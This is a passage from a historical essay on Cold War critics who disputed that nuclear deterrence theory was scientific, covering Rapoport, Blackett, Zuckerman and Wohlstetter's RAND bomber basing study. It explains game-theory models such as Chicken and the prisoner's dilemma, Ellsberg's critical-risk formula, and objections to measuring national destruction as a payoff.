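# Cold War critics of nuclear deterrence theory's claim to scientific rigor

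## What the deterrence theorists claimed, and the tools they used

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit them. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of American civilian strategists hoped to build a formal deterrence theory, which would derive conclusions about deterrence from game theory, decision theory or quantitative models. They were mainly economists and political scientists, with a few mathematicians, and many worked at RAND, a research corporation in Santa Monica, California, funded largely by the US Air Force. They used calculations to compare future weapons, borrowed ideas from game theory, and in some cases presented the results as science.

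Several critics denied that the results were scientific. The most persistent were Anatol Rapoport, himself a game theorist; Philip Green, a political scientist; and P.M.S. Blackett, a British physicist who had organized military research during the Second World War. Bernard Brodie, a leading strategist, joined them late in life.

### The problem of the 1950s

The Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear device in 1949, which Slantchev (2014) treats as the end of the first phase of American nuclear doctrine. For more than a decade afterward, the United States relied mostly on bombers for retaliation, and an enemy could destroy them on the ground.

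Albert Wohlstetter, who had studied bomber bases at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence requires the power to strike back after a surprise attack, which even a large force may lack. Many informed people at the time thought that neither side would start a war if each could ruin the other. One journalist had remarked that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, the chance of one of them surviving an attack on that scale would be about one in a million.

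Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for any retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Losses at these hurdles multiply, so a force that loses half its strength at each of the last five is left with about three percent of it. The choice among bombers, missiles and submarines was therefore, in Wohlstetter's words, "essentially quantitative", but the estimates were unreliable. The estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957. No two nuclear powers had ever fought, so there was no record of such a war to consult.

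One reason for asking civilians was their work in the Second World War, when scientists worked out how to use radar, rockets and other new devices about which the armed forces had only vague ideas. The British called this work operational research, and American Heritage traces RAND's origins to it. Another reason was the nature of the problem. Thomas Schelling, an economist, pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that medicine and economic policy each had a scholarly counterpart in the universities, while the military profession had none on any scale. He added that deterrence calls for skill in *not* using force, which officers do not automatically acquire by learning to use it. Betts recalls in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?* that Brodie had already called for a study of strategy modeled on economics.

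### Games, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. It became a field of its own in 1944, with a book by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. To describe a game, a theorist lists the players, the strategies open to each, and each player's payoff for every possible outcome, which is a number showing how much the player values that outcome. Sometimes these numbers only rank the outcomes from best to worst, but when they must also show which gambles among the outcomes a player would accept, the sizes of the gaps between them matter too.

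In a zero-sum game, such as two-handed poker, whatever one player gains the other loses. Game theory gives firm advice for such games, which is to pick the strategy whose worst possible result is least bad. In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, a paper drawn from lectures to Air Force audiences, Hitch (1955) accepted this advice for zero-sum games but said that the United States was never really playing one, except perhaps at the lowest operational level. Two nuclear powers are in a non-zero-sum game, because both can lose nearly everything and both gain by avoiding war.

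Theorists analyze such games by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for every player. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Zagare (2018) sets out for two nuclear states, A and B, in *Explaining the Long Peace*. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, with 4 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst.

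| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 (equilibrium) |

If B waits, A does better by attacking (4 against 3). If B attacks, A still does better by attacking (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both attack and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had waited. If the players meet repeatedly, cooperation can also be an equilibrium under some conditions, but no one expects to fight an all-out nuclear war more than once.

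Chicken differs only in that the worst outcome is the one in which neither side yields, as when two drivers head toward each other and neither swerves.

| Chicken | B gives way | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 (equilibrium) |
| **A holds firm** | 4, 2 (equilibrium) | 1, 1 |

In the game of Chicken, a player whose opponent is certain to hold firm does better by swerving, so each player wants to be visibly unable to swerve. There are two equilibria, one for each possible winner, and the payoff table gives no basis for choosing between them. Collision is never an equilibrium, because either player would gain by swerving. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* identifies Chicken as the model underlying a whole school of deterrence theorists' view of the nuclear relationship, and adds that choosing this game rules out a rational war before the analysis begins.

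The strategists of the 1950s did not work with these two tables. In *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, O'Neill (1990) found that the Chicken table first appeared in 1965, in the work of Rapoport, a critic of the strategists. The philosopher and peace campaigner Bertrand Russell had earlier compared the arms race to the teenage dare, and Schelling and others adopted the analogy without the mathematics.

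### Systems analysis

RAND's strategists made far more use of systems analysis, the comparison of whole future weapons systems or policies by estimated cost and effectiveness. Hitch gave it five elements: an objective, alternative ways of reaching it, the cost of each, a model connecting all of these, and a criterion for choosing. Wartime operational research had the same elements but addressed much easier questions. An analyst in 1943 might ask which formation bombers should fly over Germany. The aircraft, bombs and targets were given, the criterion was obvious (fewest losses for a given amount of destruction), and there were perhaps sixteen cases to compare. When the question is what bomber to develop for ten years ahead, all of these become variables. Ten variables with four possible values each make more than a million combinations. The analyst can't rely on best guesses either, because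 if each of ten guesses has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 percent.

Game theorists start from payoffs and work out what players who know each other's situation would do. Systems analysts work mostly at an earlier stage, estimating what a weapon would cost and achieve. They may treat the enemy's behavior as fixed or try it out in a war game with human players, and they can use game theory as one aid among several. Hitch, who described game theory as in its infancy, gave an example. The RAND analysts' intuition was to spread any additional air defenses over targets that had none. Game theory implied that the additional defenses should go to targets already defended, because a weakened attacker must concentrate on the most valuable ones.

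A more typical study involved no game. Air Force doctrine gave certain interceptors enough armament for a 50 percent chance of destroying a bomber, which sounded excellent to men who remembered the last war. RAND's analysts calculated the cost of the whole system and found that getting an interceptor into firing position was so expensive that extra rockets would barely change the total, yet they would raise the number of bombers destroyed by nearly half. Hitch acknowledged that the study had not been strictly necessary, since some officers had surely reached the same answer without even a rough calculation on paper.

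Critics and later historians often treated the two methods as one. O'Neill calls it a myth that game theory shaped nuclear strategy. He counts a work as game theory only if it states its assumptions precisely and derives each side's best strategy, and by that test the classical literature contains only two published sets of game models, Morton Kaplan's and Schelling's. A survey of 177 non-governmental strategists found two mathematicians. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, estimated in 1965 that his institute's reports would fill twenty feet of shelf, and that he could count on one hand the pages that discussed any concept from game theory. Even military analysts doubted the theory's usefulness. A speaker at a meeting in January 1964, whose talk RAND later reproduced as a paper, called this "prevailing pessimism" premature. O'Neill's test is strict, and it excludes writers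 who borrowed the vocabulary of games without the derivations. Still, an objection to game theory itself does not apply to most of what the strategists wrote.

### Proof, prediction or clearer thinking

Calling this work scientific could mean that it proved a policy right, that it predicted what governments would do, or only that it helped people think clearly. Each claim needs different support. A proof of a policy is only as good as its premises, some of which will be about what a country ought to value. A prediction has to match what governments actually do. The claim to clarify is much easier to support, since the model only has to help a reader see something they had missed, but it doesn't justify saying that mathematics has settled the matter.

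Morton Kaplan, of the University of Chicago, came closest to offering a proof. In *The Calculus of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kaplan (1958) tried to show that threatening to counterattack is the best strategy against aggression, and that the most effective threat is nuclear. He took his method from the mathematician John Nash, who had studied two people with goods to trade, each of whom gets zero if they fail to agree. Nash set conditions for a reasonable settlement: no other settlement should make one party better off without hurting the other, parties in equal positions should get equal payoffs, the scale used to measure payoffs should not affect the settlement, and adding options should not change the settlement unless one of the new options replaces it. Only the settlement that maximizes the product of the two gains meets all these conditions. Kaplan applied this to war by assigning zero to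 the complete destruction of both sides and treating any lesser outcome as a trade. In his example, counterattack leaves each player with 80, because each loses 15 on defense and 5 on attack.

Nash's theorem is sound, but the matching losses of 15 and 5 are those of two imagined players. The result applies to Washington and Moscow in 1958 only if their losses were similar. Whether the word "best" in Kaplan's thesis is justified depends on the same condition.

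Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, used similar notation for a much more modest purpose. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, asked when a Soviet government would prefer waiting to launching an all-out attack. Let N be its payoff if no such war occurs, F its payoff if it strikes first, and S its payoff if the United States strikes first. Let *q* be the probability, in Soviet eyes, that an American attack is coming. Waiting then brings N with probability 1 − *q* and S with probability *q*, while striking brings F. Deterrence holds as long as

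(1 − *q*)N + *q*S > F.

Solving for *q* gives the level of fear at which the Soviet government would be indifferent between the two:

critical risk = (N − F) / (N − S).

Suppose, for illustration, that N is 100 and S is 0. If American bombers are so exposed that striking first is worth 80, the critical risk is 20 percent, meaning that a suspected 20 percent chance of an American attack is enough to make striking first look as good as waiting. If the American weapons are in submarines instead, so that striking first is worth only 20, the critical risk rises to 80 percent.

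Ellsberg applied the scheme to a real proposal to place unprotected medium-range missiles in Europe. Its supporters reasoned that more American missiles would make a Soviet first strike less attractive. The effect would be slight, because the Soviet Union could easily destroy the missiles in a surprise attack. But they would do terrible damage if the United States struck first. In the invented numbers, F might fall from 80 to 78 and S from 0 to −100, which lowers the critical risk from 20 percent to 11. The missiles would also make an American first strike more rewarding for Washington, which gives Moscow more reason to expect one. Missiles meant to deter an attack could therefore make one more likely. This argument requires only a rough idea of which payoffs change a lot and which change a little, so it is much more reliable than Kaplan's 80.

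Ellsberg declined to call the scheme a game, and O'Neill classes it as decision theory, the study of one party's best choice given its own estimates of what may happen. The analyst assumes the probability *q*, whereas a game theorist would try to deduce it from the other side's position. The Soviet payoffs were American guesses, and Ellsberg allowed for impulsive decisions and for subordinates acting without orders. He wrote that the framework was "in no sense a machine for providing answers", but that analysts could use it to raise useful questions and give proposed answers a preliminary test. He defended it on the grounds that policy makers who rejected such models as too simple went on to use cruder ones that they never wrote down.

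Wohlstetter is harder to place. The boldest claim attributed to him, that systems analysis applies "the method of science to the analysis of political-military strategic alternatives", comes secondhand from a hostile critic, Green, in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*. In his own lecture, *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1958) said that the method was neither model construction nor game building, and no substitute for sense. Its advantage, he said, was that it made assumptions explicit, so people could object to them. In a 1963 passage reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), he warned against sweeping predictions tied to calls for urgent action. Yet *The Delicate Balance of Terror* forecast that at critical moments in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter an attack, and pressed for hard choices about forces and bases. Though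 well hedged, this prediction was also tied to a policy, and it rested on an estimate of what a sensible Soviet planner would do.

Schelling complained in his opening chapter, "The Retarded Science of International Strategy", that there was no scientific literature on deterrence to compare with the literature on inflation, Asiatic flu or smog. He proposed to treat most conflicts as bargaining, in which each side tries to influence the other's choice by shaping its expectations. He wanted to work out what makes a threat believable, whether a threat must come with a promise to hold back if the other side complies, and how people bind themselves to do what they would later rather not do. Some of the results go against common sense. An army can strengthen its position by burning the bridges behind it, because the enemy then knows the army cannot retreat. The secret ballot protects voters because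 they cannot prove how they voted, which makes threatening them useless.

The whole program assumed that the parties calculate their advantage consistently. Schelling defended the assumption as "productive" because it lets the theorist reason from the participants' point of view. He proposed using the results as a "bench mark" and left open whether they would be a good approximation of reality or a caricature. He said game theory's promise in international strategy was "so far unfulfilled", and he blamed social scientists who treated strategy as a branch of mathematics.

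These are claims to clarify, not yet to predict. But the same chapter lists what "we have learned" about deterrence, for instance that a threat of all-out retaliation gives an enemy who means to ignore it every reason to begin with an all-out strike. Schelling derived that by reasoning about incentives, and no government had ever been in a position to confirm it. Green suspected that readers would take such sentences for the findings of an expert discipline and conclude that anyone who opposed nuclear deterrence was biased or ignorant.

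Twenty years later, in a new preface, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former British defense minister who had once been a prominent Marxist economist. Strachey said the book had transformed his thinking by showing him that a conflict could itself be non-zero-sum. Schelling had been trying to guess which of the book's subtler ideas was responsible. Before reading it, Strachey had always supposed that conflict and common interest could be separated where they occurred together.

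## Blackett and Wohlstetter on whether a war that never happened can be analyzed

Blackett had won a Nobel Prize in physics and had a wartime record that few of the American strategists could match. He promoted the chain of radar stations that was critical in the Battle of Britain, and he helped devise the convoy system that protected Atlantic shipping from German submarines. In "Critique of Some Contemporary Defence Thinking", published in *Encounter* in April 1961, he objected that nuclear strategists had nothing like the data on which wartime operational research had depended. Like Blackett, Solly Zuckerman, another British scientist who had advised wartime commanders, thought the strategists were studying imagined events. He later described Blackett in *The New York Review of Books* as the father of operational research "as it applies to real, not imagined, events".

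### The objection from wartime experience

Zuckerman recalled in The New York Review of Books that he helped found a wartime unit called RE8, which compared the physical damage from bombs that fell on Britain with their economic and social effects. The unit used this comparison as a rough yardstick to estimate, from photographs, what British bombs were doing to Germany. Analysts of nuclear war had no such yardstick, because the only two atomic attacks had struck a country without atomic weapons.

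Blackett warned that without such observations, an abstract military model's answers depend on its assumptions. He particularly objected to the strategists' assumption that Soviet planners would trust the West's peaceful intentions, when the same strategists held that the West must plan against whatever the Soviet Union was able to do. In *Studies of War* (1962), in a passage about Wohlstetter, he called it absurd to think that Soviet planners would rely on "our own estimate of our moral character". This is a fair criticism of anyone who calls American forces purely defensive and says no more, but it does not apply to Ellsberg, whose formula for critical risk starts from Soviet fear of an American attack.

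The Spectator's *Trigger Fingers* (1961) summarized Blackett's view of the nuclear balance with approval. He thought the risk of retaliation was by then so great that no rational statesman was likely to plan an aggressive war, and that the main danger came from frightened, vengeful or mad people. Wohlstetter had already disputed this position in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, naming Blackett and Winston Churchill among the eminent people he thought were wrong to believe that the balance maintained itself.

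But Blackett had no more data on nuclear war than Wohlstetter did, and if that lack rules out confidence that deterrence is fragile, it also rules out confidence that it is sturdy. Even a good record can mislead when weapons change. In 1948 Blackett wrote that a determined people would learn to endure atomic bombing, as the Germans had endured ordinary bombing. Wohlstetter complained that by 1961 Blackett was relying on the threat to Soviet cities to keep the peace. The arrival of hydrogen bombs gave Blackett good reason to change his mind, but he had not anticipated them from the wartime evidence.

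Zuckerman made a similar charge in the early 1960s and repeated it in The New York Review of Books in July 1985, when he reviewed the historian Gregg Herken's book about the strategists. He wrote that they had applied game theory and probability calculations to situations they had usually invented. In his view, methods designed for the neatly defined variables of a laboratory experiment could not deal with the reactions of an enemy or of one's own leaders. He added that the strategists had told the Air Force little it didn't know. Wohlstetter had worried about a surprise attack on bomber bases, but wartime commanders had already understood that danger and scattered their squadrons over hundreds of airfields.

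### Wohlstetter's reply

Wohlstetter first answered Blackett in "Sin and Games in America", a 1964 essay in a volume on game theory edited by the economist Martin Shubik. The two disagreed about whether game theory had harmed strategy and whether RAND's work, including Wohlstetter's, had any military relevance. Wohlstetter later said the essay dealt with only a fraction of Blackett's misunderstandings.

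Wohlstetter went into much more detail in his letter to The New York Review of Books in November 1985. His argument rested on one example, the study of bomber bases he had led at RAND from 1951. He wrote that the study was empirical and that game theory "played no role at all" in it. Blackett could not have known this in 1961, because the study was still top secret and closed to foreigners. Zuckerman could have read it any time after 1962, but he admitted he had never heard of it until he opened Herken's book.

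### The bomber basing study

In the spring of 1951 the Air Force's Assistant for Bases asked how best to base the bomber force for the rest of the decade. Work began that summer. RAND recorded in the report on a follow-up study that the work sped up in 1952 at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff. The team finished the main analysis in 1953. The full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), followed in April 1954 and set out the results for the force planned for 1956 to 1961.

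The difficulty was the bombers' range. Most of the force would consist of about 1,600 B-47 jets, including the reconnaissance version. The report gave the B-47 a combat radius of 1,750 nautical miles, meaning it could fly that far to a target and return without refueling. (Wohlstetter's 1985 letter gives 2,100.) Even the American bases closest to the Soviet Union were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from its industrial targets. The Air Force had therefore planned to move the B-47s to bases overseas once a war began and fight from there.

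The team examined how the cost and strength of the force depended on the distances from its bases to their targets, the best points for entering Soviet defenses, their source of supply, and the places from which the enemy could attack them. These considerations conflicted, because a base close enough to strike the Soviet Union easily was also easy for Soviet forces to attack.

Extending a B-47's radius from 1,750 to 3,600 nautical miles by refueling it in the air tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 multiplied the cost by ten. A base used only for refueling on the ground added about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. Such bases also helped bombers evade Soviet defenses. Bombers flying directly from the United States would arrive from the north, where Soviet fighters could gather to meet them, while bombers that stopped for fuel around the edges of the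 Soviet Union could approach from several sides, including from the south under cover of darkness.

In peacetime, one overseas location cost about as much to supply as another, but operating from any of them raised the cost of a wing by more than half.

The largest differences were in vulnerability. Soviet medium bombers could reach all of the planned overseas operating bases, and about five-sixths of the overseas bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, where radar gave little warning. The team estimated that a mass Soviet attack using 120 bombs could also destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers in the United States if warning was inadequate. With enough warning, crews could fly most of those aircraft away and keep losses below 20 percent, but crews overseas would seldom have time to do so.

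Wohlstetter and colleagues then combined these effects in simulated campaigns against Soviet industry and compared four ways of basing the same aircraft.

| Basing system | Main result |
|---|---|
| Operating bases overseas, close to Soviet territory | Short flights, but costs rose steeply with the size of the Soviet attack |
| Operating bases overseas, farther back | Expensive to extend the bombers' range and still exposed; the worst of the four |
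| Bases in the United States, refueling in the air | Safer on the ground, but a campaign cost about 3.2 times as much as with ground refueling |
| Bases in the United States, refueling on the ground overseas | The cheapest, and little affected by the size of the Soviet attack |

Much depended on how many bombs the Soviet Union would have, and the team admitted that it had "no reliable knowledge" of Soviet capabilities in 1956, so it tried different numbers. Against 30 bombs and 200 Soviet bombers, the forward overseas bases did better than air refueling but worse than ground refueling. Against 120 bombs and 400 bombers, they became as expensive as air refueling. Ground refueling stayed ahead in both cases because a bomb dropped on an empty runway destroys no bombers, whereas an enemy can overcome extra bases with more bombs and shelters with bigger ones. A bomber would spend only two or three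 hours at a refueling base near enemy territory, at times the enemy would find hard to predict.

The team also considered the best argument for staying overseas, which was that shorter flights allow more frequent attacks. In an earlier working paper, *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) had raised the possibility that bombers based overseas could attack over 2.5 times as often as the same bombers based at home. In the 1954 report, the team assumed only twice the strike rate for the overseas bombers. Even so, the force based at home destroyed targets faster for the same budget, because the overseas force had to spend so much on supplies, defenses and bombers that would never leave the ground.

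The recommendation was to keep the bombers in the United States, behind the radar network, and to use overseas bases mainly for fuel. The Air Force already planned to operate its heavy bombers in roughly this way.

According to Wohlstetter's letter to The New York Review of Books, the team gave 92 briefings in 1953, and a committee of the Air Staff spent months on a draft of the full report. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, adopted the main recommendation in October 1953. The Air Force Council endorsed it the next month, and exercises in 1954 and 1955 tested the new method. Zuckerman had repeated Herken's story that General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, lost his temper a few minutes into a briefing on the study in 1955. Wohlstetter replied that no such briefing took place, and that LeMay had accepted the main recommendation a year and a half before its supposed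 date.

Wohlstetter also wrote that the new system saved some 9 billion dollars at 1953 prices, but he did not show the calculation. In 1954 his team had expected the preferred system to need roughly as many bombers as the Air Force already planned to buy, and somewhat fewer tankers. The 9 billion is therefore probably how much more the same striking power would have cost under the old plan. If so, it is an estimate that depends on the same simulated campaigns as the rest of the study.

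### From bases to deterrence

The basing study convincingly answers the charge that RAND's analysts invented their problems. The Air Force asked the question, and the answer relied mostly on things that could be measured, such as fuel, range, construction costs, and the reach of radar. Experienced officers could check those figures, and crews could practice the refueling stops. Wohlstetter was also right, or nearly right, about game theory. The team considered how a clever enemy would respond, for instance by moving fighters north, and suggested random timing to make the bombers harder to catch. But those ideas require only the ordinary military assumption that the enemy will adapt. The team based its comparison of the four systems on costs and losses.

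The study also partly addresses Blackett's warning about assumptions. The assumed number of Soviet bombs affected the results, but the preferred system still came out ahead when the team quadrupled that number. The team tested other assumptions less. Most of the simulated campaigns used a single set of industrial targets, and the team accepted that overseas bases would look better if the Soviet atomic force proved much smaller than expected. The findings also held only for a short period. In the same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defenses recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles arriving with almost no warning.

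None of this work measured what would deter the Soviet Union. The simulated campaigns began after war had broken out, and the team compared basing systems by the cost of destroying Soviet industrial targets, so it did not need to know how likely a Soviet attack was or how many surviving bombers would be enough to prevent one. Ground refueling was much safer than operating from overseas bases and much cheaper than refueling in the air, so the Air Force had reason to adopt it whatever Soviet leaders were thinking.

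Wohlstetter claimed more for the study than that. He wrote in his letter to The New York Review of Books that the second-strike theory, his argument that deterrence requires forces able to survive a surprise attack, "grew out of this empirical study". The study supports one step in the argument, because it showed that the bombers might not survive under the existing plan, and bombers destroyed on the ground plainly cannot retaliate. But the conclusion that deterrence was in danger also depends on claims that research on fuel and runways could not establish: that Soviet leaders would notice the weakness, trust their own estimate of it, and want to act on it despite the risk that some bombers would get through.

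The same gap appears in judging how much retaliation is enough. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1964) noted that estimates of the casualties the United States might accept in a nuclear exchange ran from two million to almost 100 million. If Americans could disagree by a factor of about fifty over their own country, they had little chance of estimating the figure for a government whose values they did not share. On this point, Zuckerman's objection about an enemy's reactions is sound, and the basing study does not answer it.

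The public argument about deterrence contained even less of the evidence. Wohlstetter pointed out that *The Delicate Balance of Terror* omitted his team's findings on how vulnerable the bombers had been. Readers of the essay got the general claim that deterrence is difficult, and some made it stronger. *Air Force* magazine drew on Wohlstetter to argue that American deterrent strength must be "overwhelming", although his team had found that a better choice of bases could do more for the bomber force than a larger budget.

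## Rapoport on payoffs that cannot be measured and games without a single solution

Wohlstetter could answer Blackett with a study that used no game theory, but strategists who used it faced a critic who was harder to answer, Anatol Rapoport, who knew the mathematics better than most of them. According to Simpson's *Game Theory and Peace Research* (2018), Rapoport came from Ukraine, performed internationally as a concert pianist until 1937, and then took a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Chicago. He served as an Air Force captain during the war. In *Three Modes of Conflict*, Rapoport recalled visiting the university on leave, in uniform, and being unable to enter the building where he had studied because mathematicians there were doing secret work on an atomic reactor.

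Rapoport taught at the University of Michigan from 1955 and ran laboratory experiments on games there. He also started the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* with the economist Kenneth Boulding and others. The founders leaned toward pacifism, but they published Schelling in the journal's first volume.

Rapoport attacked how people used game theory, not the theory itself. In the preface to *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), he credited the standard textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa with convincing him that the theory's failures matter more than its mathematical successes (quoted in Tomas Rangil, *The Making of a "Science of War and Peace"*, 2006). He thought these failures force anyone studying conflict to consider ethics, social structure and psychology. In *The Use and Misuse of Game Theory* (Scientific American, December 1962), he told general readers that the technique could not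 solve human conflicts but that people could learn from it what solving them would take. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), he used the argument against the nuclear strategists. He also objected on moral grounds to analysis that ignores human feeling, but the technical case does not depend on that objection.

He kept to this position for decades. In *Game Theory Defined*, Rapoport (1992) separated normative theory, which deduces what a rational player would do and belongs to mathematics, from descriptive theory, which tries to predict what people will do. He wrote that normative results do not carry over to descriptive theory.

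### Putting a number on national destruction

Many results in game theory require an interval scale, on which the gaps between outcomes can be compared as well as their order. Temperature in degrees Celsius is measured on such a scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, although the position of zero is arbitrary.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to build such a scale from a person's choices among gambles. Suppose someone would rather win a car than a bicycle, and a bicycle than nothing. The theorist assigns 100 to the car and 0 to winning nothing, then offers the person either the bicycle for certain or a lottery ticket for the car. If the person finds the two equally attractive when the ticket has a 5 percent chance of winning, the bicycle is worth 5. A theorist needs these numbers whenever chance enters the problem, because the calculation then averages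 payoffs, and rankings can't be meaningfully averaged.

Rapoport objected that nobody can build such a scale for national destruction. To place the loss of the Soviet Union on it, an analyst would have to know how much risk of that loss Soviet leaders would accept to get, say, the Western powers out of Berlin. The leaders might disagree or have no settled answer, and they would have good reason to exaggerate if an adversary asked them. The psychologist D. W. Harding, reviewing several of Rapoport's books in The New York Review of Books in May 1970, added that a rough guess looks exact once someone writes it as a number, and readers may forget how rough it was.

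Robert Aumann, a mathematician who later shared a Nobel Prize with Schelling, reviewed Rapoport's 1960 book in *The Game of Politics* (1962). He called it excellent reading but objected strongly to a few pages about the advice that game theorists give to players in zero-sum games. He wrote that the reasoning behind that advice was sounder than Rapoport made it appear, and that Rapoport's discussion rested on "serious misunderstandings of utility theory", the theory of how to represent preferences by numbers.

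Utility theory rules out one simple version of the measurement objection, the common complaint that an average is irrelevant to someone who will play only once, or that no unit can express the horror of a nuclear war. Payoffs in this theory represent which gambles a player would accept, not how horrible an outcome is. A player with consistent preferences will therefore choose the option with the higher average payoff even in a single play. If a government's preferences about risk are consistent, its payoff for national destruction can be given a number.

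The analyst does not know the players' preferences. Aumann noted that the word "prefer" has no definition inside the mathematical model, and that someone must translate it into its everyday meaning before the theory has any significance for real life. Analysts have at least some record of the choices poker players and business firms make, but they had hardly any for nuclear war, so Aumann's correction does not answer Rapoport's objection on that point.

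### How much depends on the missing number

The game of Chicken shows how much harm the ignorance does. The following illustration is not Rapoport's. Suppose each side gets 0 if both give way. If only one gives way, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, each gets −C, where C is greater than 1.

| Chicken with numbers | B gives way | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
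| **A holds firm** | 1, −1 | −C, −C |

The game has the two equilibria already described, in which one side wins and the other gives way. It also has a third, called a mixed equilibrium, in which each side leaves its choice to chance. Let *p* be the probability that B holds firm. A's average payoffs are then

giving way: −*p*

holding firm: (1 − *p*) − C*p*.

If one of these were higher, A would always choose it. A is willing to leave the choice to chance only if they are equal, which happens when *p* = 1/C. The same reasoning applies to B, so each side holds firm with probability 1/C, and both hold firm with probability 1/C².

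C also determines the largest gamble a side would take. Instead of giving way alone, the side would accept a risk of collision of up to 2/(C + 1) for a chance to win.

| C | Largest acceptable risk of collision | Chance that each side holds firm | Chance of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

An analyst would therefore need to know whether leaders in Washington and Moscow would have run an 18 percent risk of nuclear war to turn a humiliation into a victory, or only a 2 percent risk. Both figures are believable, but war is a hundred times more likely in the first case. Over fifty separate crises of this kind, the chance of at least one collision would be about 40 percent if C is 10 and about half a percent if C is 100.

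The same happens with other invented payoffs. Simpson, explaining the game as Rapoport taught it, gives each driver 1 if both swerve, 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −100 for a crash. In the mixed equilibrium, the drivers crash about 0.8 percent of the time. Changing the crash payoff to −1,000 lowers that figure to about 0.008 percent.

Suppose that a collision would mean a loss of 10 for A and 100 for B. In the mixed equilibrium, B holds firm 10 percent of the time and A only 1 percent, because each side's probability must make the *other* side willing to leave its choice to chance. Few people would accept this as a description of how governments behave in a crisis, since one would expect the side with more to lose to be more timid. But if the theorist discards the mixed equilibrium, the probability of collision is zero in both of the remaining equilibria. The same table thus supports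 different estimates of the danger even when C is known.

### Too many equilibria

Zero-sum games do not have this problem. Suppose a defender can protect one of two targets, worth 3 and 1, and an attacker can strike one of them, destroying it only if it is unprotected. If the defender protects the larger target at random three-quarters of the time, the average loss is 0.75 whichever target the attacker strikes. If the attacker strikes the larger target at random a quarter of the time, the average gain is 0.75 whichever target the defender protects. Each side can therefore guarantee an average result of 0.75 without guessing what the other is thinking. Von Neumann proved that every zero-sum game between two players with a finite number of strategies has a value of this kind. The value still depends on having the right numbers for the targets, but a given set of numbers yields only one value.

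The rule behind this solution is to prepare for the worst. That makes sense in a zero-sum game because the enemy's best move is also the one that hurts you most. When both sides can lose, that may no longer be true, and the rule loses its justification. Simpson reports that Rapoport applied the rule to Chicken and found that both drivers would swerve, since losing face is better than dying. But a driver who expects the other to follow the rule does better by driving straight on, so each has a reason to abandon it.

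Looking for equilibria instead does not solve the problem. If a zero-sum game has several, they all have the same value, and players can aim for different ones without changing their payoffs. But in Chicken, if each player plays its part in the equilibrium where it wins, they crash.

Rapoport was right about this, and Schelling agreed with him. Tomas Rangil shows that both started by objecting that theorists had concentrated on zero-sum games, which fit few real conflicts, and that both turned to psychology where game theory gave no single solution. Schelling's answer was the focal point, an outcome that people settle on because it stands out and each expects the other to notice it. In his best-known example, two people who must meet in New York but cannot communicate tend to think of Grand Central Station at noon. He had struggled to put the idea into words until he talked with Boulding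 in New Haven.

Focal points plausibly explain how two governments might avoid a collision, for instance by treating a border or the first use of a nuclear weapon as a line that both can see. But this explanation depends on what people notice, which nobody can deduce from a table of payoffs. The claim that Washington and Moscow will recognize the same line therefore needs evidence about those two governments. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later proposed a general procedure for picking one equilibrium (1988), but game theorists have not agreed to treat it, or any rival, as the definition of rational play.

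In *Strategy and Conscience* Rapoport combined this sound point with a weaker charge. According to Harding's summary in The New York Review of Books, Rapoport accused the strategists of treating the Cold War as a zero-sum game. Hitch had rejected that view in 1955, and most of Schelling's book was about non-zero-sum games. Rapoport himself acknowledged in the book that the strategists had been forced to notice the non-zero-sum side of the conflict since the American nuclear monopoly ended. They could fairly say that they had chosen the right kind of game, although no one could promise a single answer for games of that kind.

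### When both players are rational and both lose

The prisoner's dilemma does have a single equilibrium, but it leaves both players worse off than if they had cooperated. In a passage that Simpson quotes from *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1965), Rapoport and his colleague Albert Chammah argued that an idea of rationality which makes perfect sense in zero-sum games "makes questionable sense in non-zero-sum games". They concluded that the concept of a rational decision needed to be re-examined.

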